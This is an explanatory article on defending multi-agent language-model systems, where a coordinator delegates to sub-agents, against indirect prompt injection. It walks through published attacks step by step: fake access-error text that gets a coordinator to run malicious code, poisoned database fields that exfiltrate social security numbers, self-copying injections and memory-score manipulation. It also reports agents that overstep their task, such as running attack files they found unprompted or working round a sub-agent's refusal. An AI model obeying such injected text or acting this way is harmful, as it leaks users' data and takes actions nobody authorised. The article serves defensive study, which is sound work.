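# Protecting multi-agent AI systems when injected text can corrupt the coordinating model

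## The coordinator, its sub-agents and the text they read

A multi-agent AI system is software in which several language models work together on one task. Often one model, the coordinator (which many engineers call the orchestrator), receives the user's request, divides it into parts and delegates them to other models, its sub-agents. Each sub-agent has its own instructions and tools, and reports back to the coordinator. Companies use these systems to answer questions using business databases, or to research a topic across many websites and send the results to staff.

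Sub-agents read web pages, emails and database records that may contain text from strangers, and a language model will sometimes obey an instruction in such text as if the user had given it. Because the models pass text to one another, an instruction that enters through one can reach another that is able to send messages, make payments or delete files.

### From a language model to a team of agents

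On its own, a language model only produces text, by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) and adding it to the text it was given. To let it act, a builder gives it tools, which are functions listed in its input with their names, purposes and arguments. When the model writes a call to a tool, an ordinary program running around the model executes the call and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a June 2025 engineering post from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Because the model can reach a database or mail server only through the surrounding program, that program can check each request and refuse it without relying on the model's judgement.

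A coordinator's list of tools can include another agent, which the coordinator calls with a message in plain language. The surrounding program runs this sub-agent on the message, through its own loop of tool calls, and returns its final answer to the coordinator as it would return the result of a database query. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) study such systems in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* and point out that each sub-agent treats the agent above it as its user. A sub-agent therefore has no separate channel to the person who made the request, and whatever the coordinator writes to it carries the user's authority.

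According to *Subagents in the SDK*, Anthropic's developer documentation, a sub-agent normally starts a fresh conversation. It receives its own standing instructions, its tool definitions, the project's instruction file and the coordinator's message, but none of the coordinator's conversation or earlier tool results. The sub-agent returns only its final message to the coordinator, not a record of what it read and tried along the way.

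Frameworks differ in how much of the conversation a sub-agent sees and whether it answers the user directly, so a builder has to check the one they use. Anthropic's own toolkit also allows a sub-agent to start with a copy of the whole conversation. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) examines open-source frameworks in which each agent can see part of the history of what the others reasoned and did. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes using agents as tools, where the coordinator keeps control of the reply, from a handoff, where a specialist takes over the conversation and answers the user itself.

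### A summary for Julie

Peters-Gill and colleagues give a small example of the layout at work. A user asks for a summary of all job applicants to go to Julie on Slack, the workplace messaging service. Their version adds a defence to every agent. Without it, the system looks like this:

| Agent | What it can call | What it reads |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Coordinator | The database agent and the notification agent | The user's request and the sub-agents' reports |
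| Database agent | `query_sql`, which queries the applicant database | The coordinator's instruction and the rows that the query returns |
| Notification agent | `send_slack_message` and `send_email` | The coordinator's instruction, with the summary inside it, and the confirmation that a message went out |

The coordinator first asks the database agent for the complete applicant information. The database agent calls `query_sql` and reports what it found. The coordinator summarizes the report and tells the notification agent to send the summary to Julie via Slack. The notification agent calls `send_slack_message` with Julie as the recipient and the summary as the message, and the coordinator tells the user the job is done.

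The agent that reads the database cannot send anything. The notification agent can send messages but cannot query the database, though it still reads text from the database because the coordinator puts that text into its instruction. It also holds `send_email`, which this job does not need.

The pairing is realistic. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, built their test system from the same two kinds of sub-agent because industry often uses the layout for data management. They note that only the coordinator has information about every agent, while each sub-agent has no information about the others. This limits what a single compromised sub-agent can do by itself. It also concentrates the risk in the coordinator, the only place where text from the database agent can become instructions to the notification agent.

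### Why builders divide the work

One model could have all three tools and do the whole job. OpenAI advises developers to start with one agent whenever they can, and to add specialists only when doing so materially improves things such as capability isolation or the clarity of the instructions.

A model can use only a limited amount of text well at one time, which is a practical reason to divide work among sub-agents. A sub-agent can search dozens of files and return a paragraph, keeping the rest out of the coordinator's context, the text it works from. Garg (2026) argues in *The Orchestrator's Tax* that saving context matters more than speed in long-running work, because each token in the coordinator's context leaves less attention for the others. He calls the essay exploratory, and it draws on a single incident, but Anthropic's documentation also lists context isolation first among the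 benefits of sub-agents.

The other major advantage of sub-agents is that they can work in parallel. Anthropic reports that a lead model with several sub-agents beat the same model alone by 90.2% on its internal research test. When asked to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the multi-agent system divided up the search and found them, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed. Some of that advantage probably comes from using more tokens. The multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and in a separate analysis of a web-browsing test, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. The company adds that multi-agent systems are poorly suited to tasks where all agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another's work.

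Specialised tools are the benefit most directly relevant to security. A sub-agent that reviews documents can be allowed to read files but not change them, so no instruction can make it overwrite one. Short reports offer much weaker protection. In the applicant example, the coordinator never sees the raw rows, but it reads a report written by a model that did, and text injected into the rows could influence that report.

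### Untrusted content and prompt injection

Untrusted content is any text, image or data that someone other than the user or the system's builder could have written or altered, wherever it is stored. A company's own database contains untrusted content if customers' complaints go into it automatically, and an applicant database almost always contains text that applicants wrote about themselves.

Prompt injection is an attack that gets a model to follow instructions against the wishes of the people it works for. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions into the model's input. In the indirect form, the attacker hides them in content that the model reads while doing someone else's task, and needs no access to the system. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among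 other systems. An attacker could place the text on a page that a search would retrieve, or email it to someone whose assistant reads the inbox. The paper describes effects including stolen data, false summaries and API calls that the user never asked for.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example from recruitment in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A firm uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides an instruction to approve the CV in its text, and the model follows it. The user is the victim and may never learn that anything happened.

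### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

In SQL injection, an older form of this problem, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. David C argues that no such fix exists for a language model, because inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'". Everything the model receives, from the builder's instructions to a stranger's web page, becomes one sequence of tokens. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the model's attention mechanism, which processes every token in that sequence in the same way.

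Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn this into a theorem. A model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and computes with those. Suppose that a given vector is equally likely to come from trusted or untrusted text, and let $P_T$ and $P_U$ be the distributions of vectors from each. The best possible detector of where the vector came from then errs at the rate

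$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_T, P_U)\bigr)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.98 the best detector is wrong 1% of the time. Any overlap rules out perfect detection, and an attacker can go looking for text that falls inside it.

The result is weaker than the word "impossible" in the paper's abstract suggests. Pant and colleagues prove the overlap only for the model's input vectors, where it is nearly obvious because the word "you" gets the same vector whoever wrote it. They assume the overlap for later stages of computation, after the surrounding text has influenced the vectors. The theorem also rules out only a guarantee, and does not establish how often a real model fails. It does not apply to a system in which something outside the model decides whether a tool call may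 go ahead.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides evidence for the assumption. Developers use role tags to mark parts of a model's input as the user's words, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning, and they train models to give each role its proper weight. Ye and colleagues tested whether a model's internal activity reflects these tags. They trained classifiers on that activity while the model processed identical web text under different tags, so that the classifiers could learn only from the tags. They then ran the classifiers on a conversation about gardening. The classifiers gave passages of the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the entire conversation was tagged as the user's words. Results were similar in other models, where text written in a user's style but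 tagged as a tool's output was still classified mostly as the user's. Style therefore affected the classification more than the tags did, and anyone who can write a web page can control its style.

Some researchers are trying to build the missing distinction between instructions and data into the model. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the vectors of data tokens so that the model receives them in a different form from instructions. LLMON puts instructions and data in separately typed blocks and trains the model to execute only the instructions named in an explicit call. Both should help, but the data still has to pass through the model that decides what to do, and both rely on training, which doesn't guarantee that the model will never follow instructions in that data.

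Ordinary models have also improved, but hidden instructions still get through. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios but had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a broad test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a rate of 3.77% for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and about 0.05% for direct ones. Builders are better off assuming that any model that reads untrusted content may at some point obey it.

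### The confused deputy

How much harm follows depends on what the model has the authority to do. In computer security, a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf is called a confused deputy. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and it would also write debugging output to any file that a user named. The directory also held the company's billing file. When a user named that file for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

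All of the compiler's code worked as its programmer had intended. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, with no way to keep them apart. He proposed tying each permission to the reference for a particular file, so that the compiler could write debugging output only where the user was entitled to write.

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because programmers cannot fully repair it as they could the compiler. He advises builders to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. In a system with several agents, the confusion can also spread. Triedman and colleagues observe that a coordinator chooses its next step from its sub-agents' reports on their tasks, which it treats as true. They distinguish the data an agent produces from its metadata, such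 as error messages and progress updates, and warn that metadata can redirect the system even where the builder has secured the data. When a sub-agent passes on an outsider's request, the request looks like the sub-agent's own report.

### Which actions, and with what in them

A system's control flow is the sequence of tools and agents it calls. In the applicant example, it runs from the database agent and `query_sql` to the notification agent and `send_slack_message`. Data flow concerns the values that end up in the arguments of those calls. In the same example, rows become a report, then a summary, and then the text of the Slack message.

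Control-flow integrity means that only trusted input decides which calls are possible. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapt the idea from ordinary software security, where it means that a program can follow only the paths set by a policy in advance. For agents, they require execution to stay within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The plan may contain branches. If the user had said "email Julie instead if there are more than fifty applicants", the number of rows could decide between Slack and email without violating control-flow integrity. It would fail if the contents of a row could add an email that no branch provided for.

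That property does not protect the contents of a permitted call. A system might make exactly the planned calls and still deliver a summary that an applicant had manipulated in his own favour. If the user had asked the system to look up the recipient in the database, a tampered record could also cause the planned call to send a correct summary to the wrong person.

Anyone who builds or evaluates such a system has to ask whether injected text can change which actions occur and whether it can change what goes into them.

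## Tracing how injected text spreads from one model to the next

Injected text can change an action only if a route leads from where an outsider wrote it to a tool that can act. A builder can find most of these routes by diagramming how text actually moves through the system, before running any attack.

### Drawing the map

Triedman and colleagues describe a multi-agent system as a directed graph in which each agent is a point and an arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can send text to the second. A security review also needs to show where outside text comes in and which tools change or send something.

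The builder starts by listing every tool call that can send, pay, write, delete or run code, and noting which agent can make it. The list includes calls that no current task needs, such as `send_email` in the applicant example. It also includes calls that read private data, since stealing data takes one call to read it and another to send it out.

The next step is to identify everything that enters each agent's context and who could have written it. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) lists user input fields, retrieved documents, API responses and database records. Builders more easily forget error messages, stored memories, files that load at the start of a session, and the names and descriptions that agents use to identify one another. Each of these plays a part in the experiments below.

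The builder then marks every agent that reads untrusted content, and every agent that receives text from a marked agent, and repeats the second step until no new marks appear. An attacker might reach any tool that a marked agent holds. For the applicant system, the map contains at least these routes:

| Who could write the text | Where it enters | How it travels | What it might reach |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
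| An applicant | The rows that `query_sql` returns | It stays inside the database agent | Further database queries, including ones the user never asked for |
| An applicant | The same rows | Database agent's report, then the coordinator's instruction to the notification agent | `send_slack_message` and `send_email` |
| Someone who controls a recipient's mail server | The text of a delivery failure notice | Notification agent's report to the coordinator | A new instruction to either sub-agent |

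All three agents end up marked on the map. The map shows the worst case because it ignores how well each model resists injected instructions. It shows which routes an attack could take, but a builder needs tests to learn how often an attack gets through. Screening outside input leaves the later parts of each route open because, as *Beyond Single-Model Injection* points out, input filters never inspect the messages that agents send one another.

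### How a false error message redirects a coordinator

An agent's report usually mixes the data the user asked for with status messages, which the coordinator uses to choose its next step. Both are ordinary sentences in the same message, so the coordinator can mistake text copied from a file for the agent's own statement about the file.

Triedman and colleagues built their main attack on this confusion. In its simplest form it runs as follows:

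1. The user asks what a file contains, and the coordinator passes the request to an agent that reads files.
2. The file holds text that imitates an access error and names running the file as the only way to see its contents. It also holds program code.
3. The file agent reports what it found.
4. The coordinator concludes that reading has failed and tells a code-running agent to run the file.
5. The code gives the attacker remote control of the computer.

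In this sequence, the file agent read the file and reported accurately, and it never obeyed the attacker. The coordinator tried another method when the first one failed, as users normally want. A builder can't simply switch that behaviour off, because a coordinator that gave up at every error would be of little use.

The operating system returns a real permission error when it refuses to open a file, whereas this false one came back as the contents of a file that had opened normally. The program around the file agent has the information to distinguish them when it reads the file, but that information is lost once the agent describes the result in prose.

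Triedman and colleagues define a hijack by the sequence of actions. The system acts as it otherwise would until an agent reads the attacker's input, and then it carries out the attacker's steps. This is a failure of control-flow integrity, because untrusted text has added an action that the user's request did not provide for.

### What the 2025 experiments found

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with little change to their default settings. They tried three of AutoGen's methods for coordinating agents. Magentic-One has a coordinator that keeps a written record of the task, Selector has a coordinator without that record, and Round Robin calls the agents in a fixed order. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

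The researchers combined three styles of false error with two wordings of the user's request and ran each pairing ten times, giving sixty runs for each combination of model, coordinator and input type. To count successes safely, they changed the code-running agent to write an identifying string to a file instead of running the attacker's code.

The table shows the share of runs in which the attack succeeded. The first figure in each cell is for a malicious local file, and the second is for a web page that led the system to download a malicious file and then open or run it.

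| Coordinator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 97% / 58% | 35% / 88% | 97% / 88% | 3% / 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 95% / 65% | 70% / 98% | 70% / 78% | 20% / 38% |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 87% / 73% | 68% / 100% | 77% / 73% | 0% / 60% |
| CrewAI, default | 68% / 62% | 48% / 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 8% / 90% | 0% / 88% | 0% / 14% | 0% / 2% |

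The paper seems to have swapped AutoGen's averages for local files and the web attack. For Magentic-One, it reports 67% for local files and 58% for the web attack, but the table cells average 58% and 67%, respectively. The averages for the other two AutoGen coordinators are reversed in the same way. The paper's headline range of 45% to 64% for malicious web pages is therefore too low for AutoGen, where the cells average between 67% and 77%.

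Three baselines help to interpret these numbers. On the equivalent harmless task, the systems read a benign local file in 96% to 100% of runs and a benign web page in 86% to 100%, depending on the model. When the user openly asked the system to run the malicious code, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it, while the two Gemini models never refused and ran it in about 40% of cases. Three injection templates from earlier research got the code to run in at most 1% of tests.

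GPT-4o never ran the code when asked to, but it did so in up to 97% of tests when running it looked like the way to fix an error. Its training against harmful requests gave little protection because nothing in the exchange looked like a harmful request.

Triedman and colleagues draw too broad a conclusion from the third baseline. They present control-flow hijacking as distinct from indirect prompt injection, which they say hardly works on these systems. But their false error is also an instruction that an attacker hid in content, and they compared it with only three older templates. The comparison shows that disguising the instruction as an error made a large difference, but not that plainly worded injections fail against multi-agent systems in general. Researchers later got several of them through.

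GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 date from 2024, so these success rates are a poor guide to how often the same text would work on a current model. The route still exists in any system whose coordinator chooses its next step by reading a description of what went wrong. A screenshot of the malicious page also worked in up to 65% of AutoGen runs, so the map should include images as well as text.

### When one agent refuses and the system goes ahead

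In several runs, the attack succeeded even though an agent had recognised the danger. In one, a CrewAI coordinator reasoned that running the file might be unsafe and decided to find a safe way to read it. It practised on a dummy file it created, then noticed that the dummy was not what the user had asked for. It went back to the original file and ran the malicious code.

In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-browsing agent then wrote some, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-running agent ran it. In some CrewAI runs, the coding agent put warnings next to the malicious code but reported success to the coordinator, which told it to go ahead.

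A refusal in these systems was only text in a report, so the coordinator could treat it as an obstacle to work around. A warning disappeared if the agent left it out of its summary. A refusal holds only if the surrounding program blocks the action for every agent. The map should therefore trace how both warnings and attacks travel.

One AutoGen system ran one of the attack files without a malicious request or page prompting it. It described a harmless file as the user had asked, then explored the rest of the folder on its own and found the attack file. Sources of untrusted content therefore include everything an agent can open, even if its task doesn't require it.

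### How an attacker used a privileged user's access

The OMNI-LEAK experiments by Naik and colleagues use almost the same layout as the applicant example, but add a safeguard that many companies would rely on. The database has a public table and a private one with employees' social security numbers, and the database agent can read the private table only when the user has permission to see it. For any other user, the agent can't detect that the table exists.

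The attacker has no such permission, so asking the system directly would fail. Instead, she puts text in the department name field of the public table. Naik and colleagues don't specify how she does this, but suggest she might be a junior employee who can add records, or a customer whose complaint is automatically entered into a database. The text does nothing until someone with the right permission asks an ordinary question about departments.

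When that happens, the database agent reads the text along with the answer and follows the injected instructions. It queries the private table, which the access rules allow because a privileged user is asking. It then reports the numbers to the coordinator, along with an instruction to send them to an outside address. The coordinator passes both on to the notification agent, which emails the numbers to that address.

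The access control worked as designed. It verified that the person using the system was entitled to the data but, as in Hardy's confused deputy problem, it could not check whether that person had requested the data.

Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks, each in two versions, one for an attacker who knows the table names and one for an attacker who doesn't. They ran each version ten times with every combination of five ordinary questions and three database sizes, for a total of 3,000 runs on each of five models. They counted a run as a leak only if the right data reached the right address. The table lists the expected number of queries per leak (runs divided by leaks, rounded up) for the small, medium and large databases, in that order.

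| Model used for every agent | Attacker knows the table names | Attacker does not know them |
| :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6, 4, 6 | 7, 7, 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17, 17, 9 | 18, 20, 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23, 17, 18 | 42, 34, 56 |
| o4-mini | 500, no leaks, no leaks | no leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no leaks | no leaks |

Hiding the table names helped GPT-4.1 somewhat and the two weakest models very little. Database size had no consistent effect on the leak rate. The attacks also disrupted the system's ordinary work, more so with larger databases. GPT-4.1 answered at least 92% of the harmless questions correctly without an attack, but only 62% to 78% with one. A user might notice that something was wrong but probably wouldn't know what it was.

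Some attacks claimed that a company policy required the data, and others demanded an answer in a fixed format that included it. o4-mini leaked data only once, to an attack claiming that the request could not proceed until someone had sent the data, which is also a false status report.

Claude Sonnet 4 leaked nothing when attackers tried to have private data emailed to an outside address, but it did leak data in another setup that Naik and colleagues tested. This setup had no notification agent, and the attacker's aim was to have the private data copied into the public table. The wording of the attacks was otherwise almost the same. When the attacker knew the table names, Claude Sonnet 4 leaked once in every 9 to 12 queries. Naik and colleagues suspect that its training had taught it to recognise phishing, and that it identified the email attacks by the outside address.

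### A robust coordinator with a weaker sub-agent

Builders often put their best model in charge and use cheaper ones for routine work. Naik and colleagues tested this arrangement and its reverse with Claude Sonnet 4, their most robust model, and GPT-4.1 mini, their most vulnerable one, against both versions of the attacks. The headings in their results table are unclear, but the first set of results is probably for the version in which the attacker didn't know the table names.

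| Coordinator | Sub-agents | Queries per leak, first set | Queries per leak, second set |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 mini | 14, 15, 16 | 6, 6, 9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84, no leaks, 250 | no leaks |

The same attacks had never worked when Claude Sonnet 4 filled every role. They worked regularly when GPT-4.1 mini read the database, even though Claude Sonnet 4 was still the coordinator. Naik and colleagues explain that GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased the attacker's instruction and obscured its intent, so the request reached the coordinator without the features that Claude Sonnet 4 would have recognised.

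Boundary laundering occurs when untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction because it has passed from one agent to another. A coordinator that sees only a summary may miss the attack, because the summary can remove the parts that look suspicious while keeping the request.

A strong coordinator can reduce the damage from a weak reader without removing it. If the first set of attacks is the one it appears to be, a system made up only of GPT-4.1 mini leaked once in 7 to 9 queries on that set, and making Claude Sonnet 4 the coordinator roughly halved the rate. On the second set, the change helped much less, if at all. In the opposite arrangement, strong readers protected a weak coordinator well, because the injected text rarely got past them.

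Triedman and colleagues ran a similar comparison on CrewAI, with an attack that stole personal data through a malicious local file. It succeeded in 65% of runs with GPT-4o as coordinator and GPT-4o-mini as sub-agents, and in 23% with the roles reversed. Through a malicious web page, the attack succeeded in 18% of runs with either pairing. They offer a different explanation, that a more capable coordinator carries out a long attack more reliably. Both mechanisms could be at work, and neither study separates them. Under either explanation, it seems safest for builders to put their most resistant model where untrusted text enters the system, even if the coordinator is strong.

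### The arithmetic of chains and entry points

Adding agents to a system can make an attack harder or easier, depending on where they go. If several steps must all succeed, each one is a chance for the attack to fail. For the email leak, the database agent has to follow the injected text, the coordinator has to pass the request on, and the notification agent has to send it. The probability of a leak is

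$$P(\text{leak}) = p_1 \times p_{2\mid 1} \times p_{3\mid 1,2}$$

where $p_1$ is the chance that the first step succeeds, $p_{2\mid 1}$ is the chance of the second given that the first has succeeded, and so on. With illustrative values of 40%, 50% and 90%, the result is 18%. If any step is impossible, so is the leak.

The conditions in the formula matter because what happens at the first step changes the text that reaches the second, and with it the chance of success there. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked the data by email when it received reports from copies of itself, but it did when the reports came from GPT-4.1 mini. Testing each model separately and multiplying the results would therefore wrongly give zero for any chain that includes Claude Sonnet 4.

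Entry points work the other way, since an attacker needs only one of them. If a system has $n$ separate routes from untrusted text to a harmful action, and route $i$ succeeds with probability $q_i$, then the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - q_i)$$

provided that the routes are independent. Ten routes that each succeed only 2% of the time also give 18%. Routes that share a model will often fail together, which makes the true figure lower than the formula suggests when the same attack is tried on all of them. But an attacker who can try different texts at each entry point gets some of that advantage back.

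So a coordinator is exposed to the weaknesses of every agent that can introduce untrusted text into a route towards its tools. An agent that reads nothing from outside adds no entry point. This fits another of Naik and colleagues' results. When they added a report-writing agent and a calendar agent, neither of which read the injected text directly, leaks became more frequent for some models and less frequent for others, with no consistent pattern. The number of agents is therefore a poor measure of risk without a map of what each one reads.

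Time adds up in the same way as entry points. Naik and colleagues warn that in a company of 100 people, a leak rate of 1 in 500 could expose sensitive data within five days, which assumes that each person makes one query a day. Five hundred queries at that rate give one expected leak. They don't make a leak certain. If the queries are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{499}{500}\right)^{500} \approx 63\%$$

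It passes 50% after about 350 queries and reaches 95% after about 1,500, or fifteen working days in this company.

The real figure could differ for several reasons. In the experiments, the injected text was always in place and every question concerned the column that held it. In a company, many queries would never touch the poisoned record, and many users would lack access to the private data. Repeated queries that return the same record are also not independent, since a text that fails once on a given model will tend to fail again. The rate itself is uncertain too, because the 1-in-500 result was a single leak by o4-mini. Even if all 500 runs were independent, one leak is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90.

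The example still shows that a low rate per query doesn't make a system safe in daily use. With GPT-4.1 mini, where the rate was about 1 in 6, the same company would expect its first leak within minutes of people starting to ask such questions.

### Injected text that copies itself

An injected instruction is usually less likely to get through a longer chain of agents. The first agent may follow it, but later agents receive only what the first one writes. If each agent passes the instruction on 80% of the time, it gets through five agents only 33% of the time.

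In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied attacks in which the injected text instructs every agent to copy it in full for the next one. The text also assigns agents tasks based on their tools and includes a running note where they collect data. For comparison, they used a plain injection that told the first agent to repeat an instruction to the second, with no instruction to pass it beyond the second.

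Researchers tested both plain and self-copying injections on chains of agents in which the first read an email, PDF or web page and the others refined its output. The tests used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The results depended heavily on how much of the conversation each agent saw. When all agents shared the complete history, even the plain injection could reach the later ones. Self-copying made attacks involving scams, malware links and manipulated content more successful, especially on GPT-3.5. For data theft in chains of more than three agents, it did slightly worse than the plain version, probably because the agents had to copy the text as well as steal the data.

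When each agent saw only part of the history, self-copying attacks succeeded about 20% less often, and a single uninfected agent was enough to stop them. The plain injection rarely got past the second agent. A shared history therefore adds arrows to the map from the agent that read the untrusted text to every agent that can see the history, bypassing any agent in between that might have stopped the attack.

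Lee and Tiwari also found that GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at recognising and ignoring the attacks, but more dangerous once it had followed one. GPT-3.5 often failed to copy the text completely or carry out the task, while GPT-4o made fewer such mistakes.

Stored memory can also keep an attack going, as a separate experiment shows. Lee and Tiwari simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. Each agent recalled the three highest-ranked entries in its memory, and the ranking depended partly on an importance score that a language model assigned. When the infectious text didn't try to influence its score, GPT-4o gave it an average importance of 1.94 out of 10, other memories crowded it out, and the infection died after three turns. When the text also contained an instruction to the scoring model, it received a 10 every time and spread to the whole town, quickly at first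 and then levelling off as uninfected agents ran out. A score that decides what an agent remembers is part of the control flow, so it belongs on the map with the model that assigns it.

Labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it lowered the attack success rate by only 5%. Using these labels together with a special symbol that marked text from other agents stopped every attack in the test. However, Lee and Tiwari wrote the attacks by hand, and they had already found a way around the symbol when it was used alone.

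*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a more recent laboratory study, gives a better idea of how far such text spreads among newer models. It tested goals and beliefs that agents pass on by persuading one another. The researchers used a language model to write and refine the texts over many rounds, keeping those that spread best. In the first setting, six agents shared a coding project. One started with the infectious text in its standing instructions and could only send messages. An agent counted as infected if, at the end, its own memory file clearly promoted the new goal.

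Harmless causes, such as concern for whales, spread in most of the models. A call for AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Adoption was low when the infected agent could reach only one colleague, mainly because that colleague seldom convinced the rest.

In the second setting, agents met in pairs and then lost their context, so the injected text could persist only in files. Agents that had stored it in the file that loads into their standing instructions infected the next agent 55% of the time. Agents that had saved it elsewhere infected the next agent only 17% of the time, mostly because they never mentioned it. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that if an agent infects each one it meets with probability $p$, the text can spread exponentially once agents meet more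 than $1/p$ others. At a 55% infection rate, two meetings per agent would be enough.

Paraphrasing had a different effect here than in OMNI-LEAK. As agents retold a message in their own words, it often kept spreading but lost its original content. A call for American dominance turned into a note about the importance of the Linux operating system. The texts that lasted included instructions for each agent to copy them word for word. A summary can therefore hide an attack from the next model. It can also weaken the attack until it is harmless, but a builder can't count on that.

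Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune, even to texts that had evolved to overcome the warning. Agents with tasks to do were also harder to infect than idle ones. When agents had to communicate through posts on a simulated social network, purely persuasive texts did not spread. The researchers conclude that the risk is "real but currently limited".

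The study is encouraging but incomplete for a system with a coordinator. The researchers put the text directly into the first agent's instructions, so they didn't test whether it could have got there through a web page or an email. The agents were equals, and no coordinator sent them messages that carried a user's authority. The warning was about text containing a request that agents spread it, but a false error message contains no such request and needs to fool only one coordinator, once.

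### A coordinator that keeps trusting a contradicted sub-agent

Several sub-agents might correct each other, because if one follows an injected instruction and another reports the danger, the coordinator has the information it needs to stop. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested what coordinators do in this situation, using eight models as coordinators and three programs for running them, in 16 combinations. Each of the 1,890 tasks gave the coordinator four sub-agents to choose from. The researchers secretly gave one of them a risky goal, such as following an instruction on a malicious web page, and left the other three working for the user.

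In one run, the user asked for a summary of the AI chip market based on a local web page. The page also contained an instruction to change a phone number in a contacts file. All four sub-agents read it, and one warned that the instruction was an injection, but another had already changed the number. The coordinator, GLM-4.7, then chose the sub-agent that had changed the number to write the summary, and asked nobody to check the contacts file. The user received a good summary, but the contacts file still had the false number.

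When another sub-agent's evidence contradicted the risky sub-agent's, the coordinator still acted on the risky evidence in 72.0% of cases on average across the 16 combinations, with a range of 48.0% to 100.0%. The paper lists 760 runs in which the coordinator did so, out of 27,826 valid runs, so the figures for individual combinations may rest on few cases. A language model made the judgements, though it agreed with human experts on this question in 92.7% of a sample of 96 runs.

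When the coordinator had to consult all four sub-agents, it adopted unsafe advice about half as often, but the share of tasks in which the risk carried through to the outcome fell by only five percentage points. Among tasks in which a sub-agent recommended something dangerous, at least one safer answer was available in 84.0% but decided the outcome in 25.0%. In nearly half of all tasks with four sub-agents, no reply contradicted another, so the coordinator had no sign that anything was wrong.

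The labels on the sub-agents influenced which ones the coordinator relied on. In some tasks, the labels showed whether each sub-agent belonged to the same model family as the coordinator. The coordinator obtained the risky answer in 25.9% of tasks with truthful labels and 74.6% with reversed labels. Agents' names and descriptions are therefore another input that an attacker may be able to alter. In tests with one coordinator model, hiding the labels improved most of Mao and colleagues' measures, although harm at the end of the task rose slightly in two of the three programs. Proving that the labels were genuine increased harm in all three, presumably because the coordinator then relied on them more.

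The surrounding program also affected what the coordinator saw. Even when the program had started every sub-agent the coordinator requested, the coordinator could see a safer answer in 65.6% of tasks under a program called OpenCode, but only 20.0% under another called OpenClaw. A design diagram would show four reports arriving in both, so the builder has to check the diagram against logs of what each model actually received.

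When contradicting evidence led the coordinator to correct itself before the first action, the risk still carried through in 13.4% of tasks, compared with 56.5% when it corrected itself afterwards. Once a sub-agent had completed a dangerous action, the system repaired the damage in only 3.9% of cases.

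## Keeping tools away from the model that reads untrusted text

Systems rarely repair the damage from a dangerous action, so builders do better to make the action impossible. The false error messages and the stolen database records both depended on outside text reaching a model that could use a dangerous tool or tell another agent to use one. If no such model reads the text, the text cannot affect which tool is used.

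### The dual-model pattern

The software developer Simon Willison proposed a design of this kind in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). It uses two language models with an ordinary program between them. The planner model takes the user's request, decides what to do and has access to the tools. The reader model processes untrusted content and has no tools, and Willison warns builders that it could "go rogue at any moment". The program, which he calls the Controller, runs the tool calls, stores the results and passes text to the reader.

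The planner has to refer to results it is not allowed to read, so the program stores each result in an opaque variable, such as `VAR1`, and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can write `VAR1` into a later call, and the program swaps in the real text when it runs that call.

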